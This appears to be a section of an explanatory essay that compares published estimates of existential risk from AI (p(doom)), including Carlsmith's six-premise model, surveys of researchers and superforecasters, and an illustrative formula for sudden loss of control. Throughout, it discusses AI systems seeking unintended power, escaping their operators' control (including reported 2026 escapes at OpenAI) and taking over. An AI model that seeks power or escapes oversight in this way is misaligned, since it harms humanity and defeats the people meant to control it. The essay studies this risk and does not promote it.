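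## Estimates of how likely it is, 2021 to 2026

How long a delay is worthwhile depends on how large the risk is. Researchers have published estimates of the risk for years, but many people first heard of them in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote a widely read post about it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a panic among people who learned that leading AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

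People call such a figure a "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Readers can rarely tell from the number alone what counts as doom, or by when it would have to happen.

### What the numbers measure

Published estimates cover several different events:

- Extinction: everyone dies.
- Takeover: AI systems seize effective control of the world, whether or not people survive.
- Disempowerment: people permanently lose the ability to decide their own future, through a takeover or gradually.
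- Existential catastrophe: anything that drastically and permanently reduces how good humanity's future can be, including extinction.

A sudden loss of control is a narrower event than disempowerment because it has to happen within hours to months. Hardly any of the published estimates are for this narrower event.

The same person's beliefs can produce very different estimates, depending on which outcome is being estimated. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover this century. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction, which would put the chance of extinction from a takeover at 5%. If half of all takeovers would happen within months, the chance of a sudden takeover would be 10%.

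*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Paul Christiano at 46% among estimates of extinction risk. But according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, he gave 22% for an AI takeover and 20% for most people dying within ten years of the first AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. That page gives his highest figure as 55%, for humanity irreversibly messing up its future in some way.

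The time span an estimate covers matters just as much. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 10% over a decade and 52% by 2100, so two people who agree completely could publish figures that differ by a factor of five. Some estimates also apply only if somebody builds very powerful AI, while others include the chance that nobody will.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In April 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, published an unusually explicit estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (revised 2022). The estimate covers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, science or persuasion. Such systems could fall well short of superintelligence.

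Carlsmith asked whether such systems would seek power that nobody intended them to have and so cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the question into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building these systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
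| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He was unsure about the third premise because a system does not have to be perfectly aligned to be safe in practice. Its operators can limit what it can do and what situations it encounters, and training that penalises visible power-seeking might remove much of the problem. On the fifth premise, he noted that $1 trillion is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is still far short of humans losing control.

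Carlsmith considered these numbers uncertain. When he tried optimistic and pessimistic values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also had doubts about the whole exercise, because detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

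In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%. He did not publish new probabilities for the individual premises at the time, but he had already told Nate Soares that he was thinking of revising the fifth. His reason was that a world with $1 trillion of damage from power-seeking AI might be much closer to losing control altogether. Doubling the probability of that premise to 80% would alone bring the total to about 10%.

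Neither figure is an estimate of sudden loss. Carlsmith chose not to assume a fast takeoff or a single dominant system, so his total includes cases in which many AI systems take power from people over decades. The total leaves out people using AI to seize power for themselves.

### The objection that multiplying gives too low an answer

In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Giving Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, he arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky used this case in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to argue against this way of estimating, and Soares applied the criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

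Soares argued that people like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they give most premises a probability somewhere near 50%. With n premises, the answer then drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject:

- three premises: 1 in 8, or 12.5%
- six premises: 1 in 64, or 1.6%

Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares thought people also fail to adjust enough for the earlier premises being true. For example, if Trump has survived three stages that were expected to end his candidacy, he is probably a stronger candidate than Silver assumed, and his estimated chance of surviving the fourth should rise a lot. A third problem is that the conclusion may come true even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith accepted this third criticism and had already added a percentage point or two for it.

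He replied that some claims do require many things to be true. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you deserves a very low probability, and splitting it up helps to show why. In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that leaving a claim whole can hide how much it requires. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this is weak evidence, because he already knew the answer he had reached with six premises.

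*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raises a different problem, that Carlsmith asks whether people avoid a catastrophe by 2070, not whether they reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. People could reach 2070 unharmed but still be at risk from dangerous systems running everywhere.

### The same problem in the other direction

Soares gave an example of how to bias the estimated chance of disaster upwards. Somebody might argue that humanity will survive until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem turns out to be fairly easy, and the research culture takes the problem seriously. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions give a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of disaster. These were not Soares's own numbers. He was arguing that a fair estimate has to consider both the conditions necessary for survival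 and those necessary for disaster.

The list only works if each item is necessary. Having less than 20 years makes disaster more likely but does not guarantee it, because alignment might take far less time if the problem is easy.

*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, written as a dialogue, makes the same complaint about a common argument for doom. One character says that perhaps two dozen things will change when AI becomes powerful enough to take over, and that people can't get them all right on the first attempt. If they had an independent 95% chance of handling each change, they would handle all 24 only 29% of the time. But one good method might deal with most of the changes at once, and the chance of success would then be much closer to 95%.

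Soares accepts that the things humanity has to get right are correlated. He thinks they mostly depend on how competent people are in a crisis, and that the response to Covid-19 showed they are not very competent. Listing more problems therefore can't lower his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about people's competence.

### The same premises with different numbers

The method of multiplying explains much less of the disagreement than the numbers people put into it. Soares also gave his own quick figures for Carlsmith's six premises. In 2022 and 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, to do the same. Carlsmith published their figures in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

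| Premise | Soares | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 85% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 90% | 40% | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 95% | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 95% | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 100% | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 69% | 5% | 0.2% |

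All three totals come from multiplying the probabilities of the same premises, yet Soares's is more than 300 times the superforecasters'. Both sets of answers show some sign of the bias he described. When asked for the overall probability, the superforecasters gave 1%, about five times what their separate medians imply. Soares's answer rose from 69% to 77% when he used three premises instead of six. But these differences are small compared with the gap between the columns.

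The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the early steps. Multiplying their first three figures gives a 42% chance that people will have strong reasons to build such systems and find safe ones much harder to make, twice Carlsmith's 21%. They were much more optimistic about what would happen once a system started causing damage. Given $1 trillion of damage, they put the chance that people would permanently lose control at 5%, whereas Soares put it at 95%.

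Soares's reason was that few systems would be strong enough to do $1 trillion of damage but too weak to overpower humanity. He also expected people to waste any warning they got, as he thought they had with Covid-19. Carlsmith imagined a rogue AI that tried to kill everyone, killed 50 million, and was stopped only when people turned off the internet. He thought the world would respond with research bans and perhaps threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might provoke that response, but considered it very unlikely that an AI would come so close to succeeding and still fail.

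The incidents of 2026 were far milder than this, yet OpenAI's two pauses, though brief, were more than Soares's prediction would suggest.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little after seeing the superforecasters' answers, because he did not find their written arguments very persuasive and was unsure how far a good record on short-term questions carries over to 2070. The sixth premise is also largely a question of ethics, where a forecasting record does not help much. The time span mattered too, as the superforecasters gave 6% for an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming somebody builds AGI by 2070.

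### Surveys and tournaments

The largest survey of AI researchers is the one AI Impacts ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15% of those invited. The other exercises were much smaller and covered different events.

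| Who answered | Year | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers | 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% |
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 59 people at a summit on existential risk | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
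| Audience at a Harvard event | 2026 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 40–60% |

For the first two rows, researchers answered nearly identical questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the second question gave the cause as people's inability to control future AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could bring about such an outcome, so the second figure should be no higher than the first, but it was twice as high. Each question went to a different, randomly chosen group of researchers, so the most likely explanation is that mentioning a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

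The mean answer to the first question was 16.2%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. In a separate question about AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of that 68% still gave at least a 5% chance of something as bad as human extinction.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculative disasters distract people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. This complaint is about priorities, so the estimates could be accurate even if it is right. The estimates may be skewed, however, if researchers who fear AI were more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, which eases this concern, but the views of the 85% who did not respond remain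 unknown. Grace and colleagues also warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting.

The survey also asked about an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct. Respondents also estimated how soon AI would become vastly better than humans at every profession, once it could do every task better and more cheaply. The median estimate was a 10% chance within two years and 60% within 30. The typical researcher in 2023 therefore considered a fast takeoff a serious possibility but did not expect one.

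These answers are now three years old, and AI has since become far more capable. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes another round carried out in 2024, whose results were still "coming soon" in October 2025.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 tournament listed in the table, participants exchanged arguments and revised their estimates. They included 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 general experts on existential risk. Grace and colleagues report that the general experts gave a median of 4.75% for extinction from AI by 2100. Participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, with medians of 12% for experts and 2% for superforecasters. Neither estimate covers a world in which everyone survives under the permanent control of machines.

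The two sides still disagreed strongly at the end. This may be weaker evidence about the arguments than it seems, because one participant later commented on Carlsmith's post that their group hardly argued.

The two polls from 2026 mainly show how much estimates depend on who attends. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted its question from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the audience gave a mean of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' figure. People who attend an event on AI risk probably worry about it more than most, but the wording also differed slightly and AI had advanced a lot since that survey. The February summit drew people who work on existential risk professionally, and their answers still ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but considered permanent disempowerment a significant possibility.

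### From above 95% to below 0.01%

Individual researchers disagree even more than these groups do. Most of the figures below come from *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which took them from other lists, so it is often unclear exactly which event and time span a figure covers.

| Person | Estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | Permanent safety would require software that never fails |
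| Eliezer Yudkowsky | above 95% | Nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the right aims, and the first failure would be final |
| Nate Soares | at least 77% by 2070 | A misaligned system could win through superior thinking alone, and people would waste any warnings |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | Companies are training agents that may pursue goals of their own |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Capabilities are improving faster than safeguards |
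| Evan Hubinger | above 10% within a decade | Developers have not yet faced the hardest part of alignment, which is overseeing systems smarter than people |
| Yann LeCun | below 0.01% | AI will improve gradually, and people will develop countermeasures |

Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gives a lower probability than Bengio, but for a much shorter period. If the risk stayed constant at his 10% a decade, it would add up to about 54% by 2100, so he may well be the more worried of the two.

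LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, gives the estimate furthest from the rest, at below 1 in 10,000. A probability that low requires great confidence in every part of his argument. Yampolskiy's 99.9% requires similar confidence in the opposite conclusion, though it is easier to defend over an unlimited time than over a few decades.

### Where the disagreement lies

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to break down arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman interview podcast. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, definitions and values. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones, then compared almost every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one.

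The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about current facts or values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that filters out manipulation by other AIs, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects discoveries to spread so quickly that nobody keeps a decisive lead. Yampolskiy expects AI to keep changing itself until some failure gets through, and thinks people could not recover from it. Like Soares and the superforecasters, they disagree about speed and recovery.

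Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and about three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the AI models had to infer. But Koçak and colleagues point out that an earlier project, in which experts with opposing views worked together for months, found that the experts disagreed about much the same things.

Evidence can in principle settle disagreements about forecasts and causes, but it has been slow to do so. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the risk. Forecasters also have no past results to learn from, because none of these predictions has reached its deadline.

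### A calculation for sudden loss

Since almost nobody has estimated sudden loss directly, it helps to build a figure from the three questions that matter most. For a fixed period, such as the years up to 2040:

P(sudden loss) = P(escape) × P(people fail to recover, given an escape) × P(a quick decision, given both)

"Escape" here means at least one highly capable, misaligned system gets beyond its operators' control. "A quick decision" means people permanently lose control within months of the escape. The values below are illustrative.

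| | Escape | Failure to recover | Quick decision | Sudden loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More optimistic | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3% |
| More pessimistic | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | about 32% |

The pessimistic estimate is almost 11 times the optimistic one, although no single factor differs by more than threefold. The probability of failing to recover makes the largest difference. If the optimist changed only that figure, to 0.6, the optimistic estimate would rise to 9%.

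The best evidence concerns escape. The escapes at OpenAI in July and September 2026 make a very low figure for the first factor hard to defend. This assumes that companies go on to build highly capable systems and that some of those are misaligned, both of which are still forecasts.

Much less evidence exists about whether people could regain control after an escape. They did so after every known escape in 2026, but those systems were far weaker than a superintelligence and mostly not trying to survive. Even ten recoveries in a row from comparable systems would not rule out a serious problem, because a 20% failure rate would still produce ten straight successes about 11% of the time.

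The second factor also has to cover every escape in the period. If there are ten, and each has an independent 2% chance of being permanent, the chance of at least one permanent loss of control is about 18%. Someone who thinks operators would nearly always regain control could therefore still have to enter a value near the optimist's 0.2.

The third factor is mostly a matter of judgement. METR's measurements suggest that AI is already speeding up AI research at one company, which makes a fast takeoff more plausible, but nobody has observed how quickly an escaped superintelligence could gain power. The third factor also depends on the second. Suppose fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, and people fail to recover from 40% of fast ones and 10% of slow ones. Then 80% of failures would follow a fast takeoff, so a forecaster who entered 50% for the third factor because half of takeoffs are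 fast would get too low an answer. A system that people already trust may have little reason to hurry, though, which would lower the third factor.
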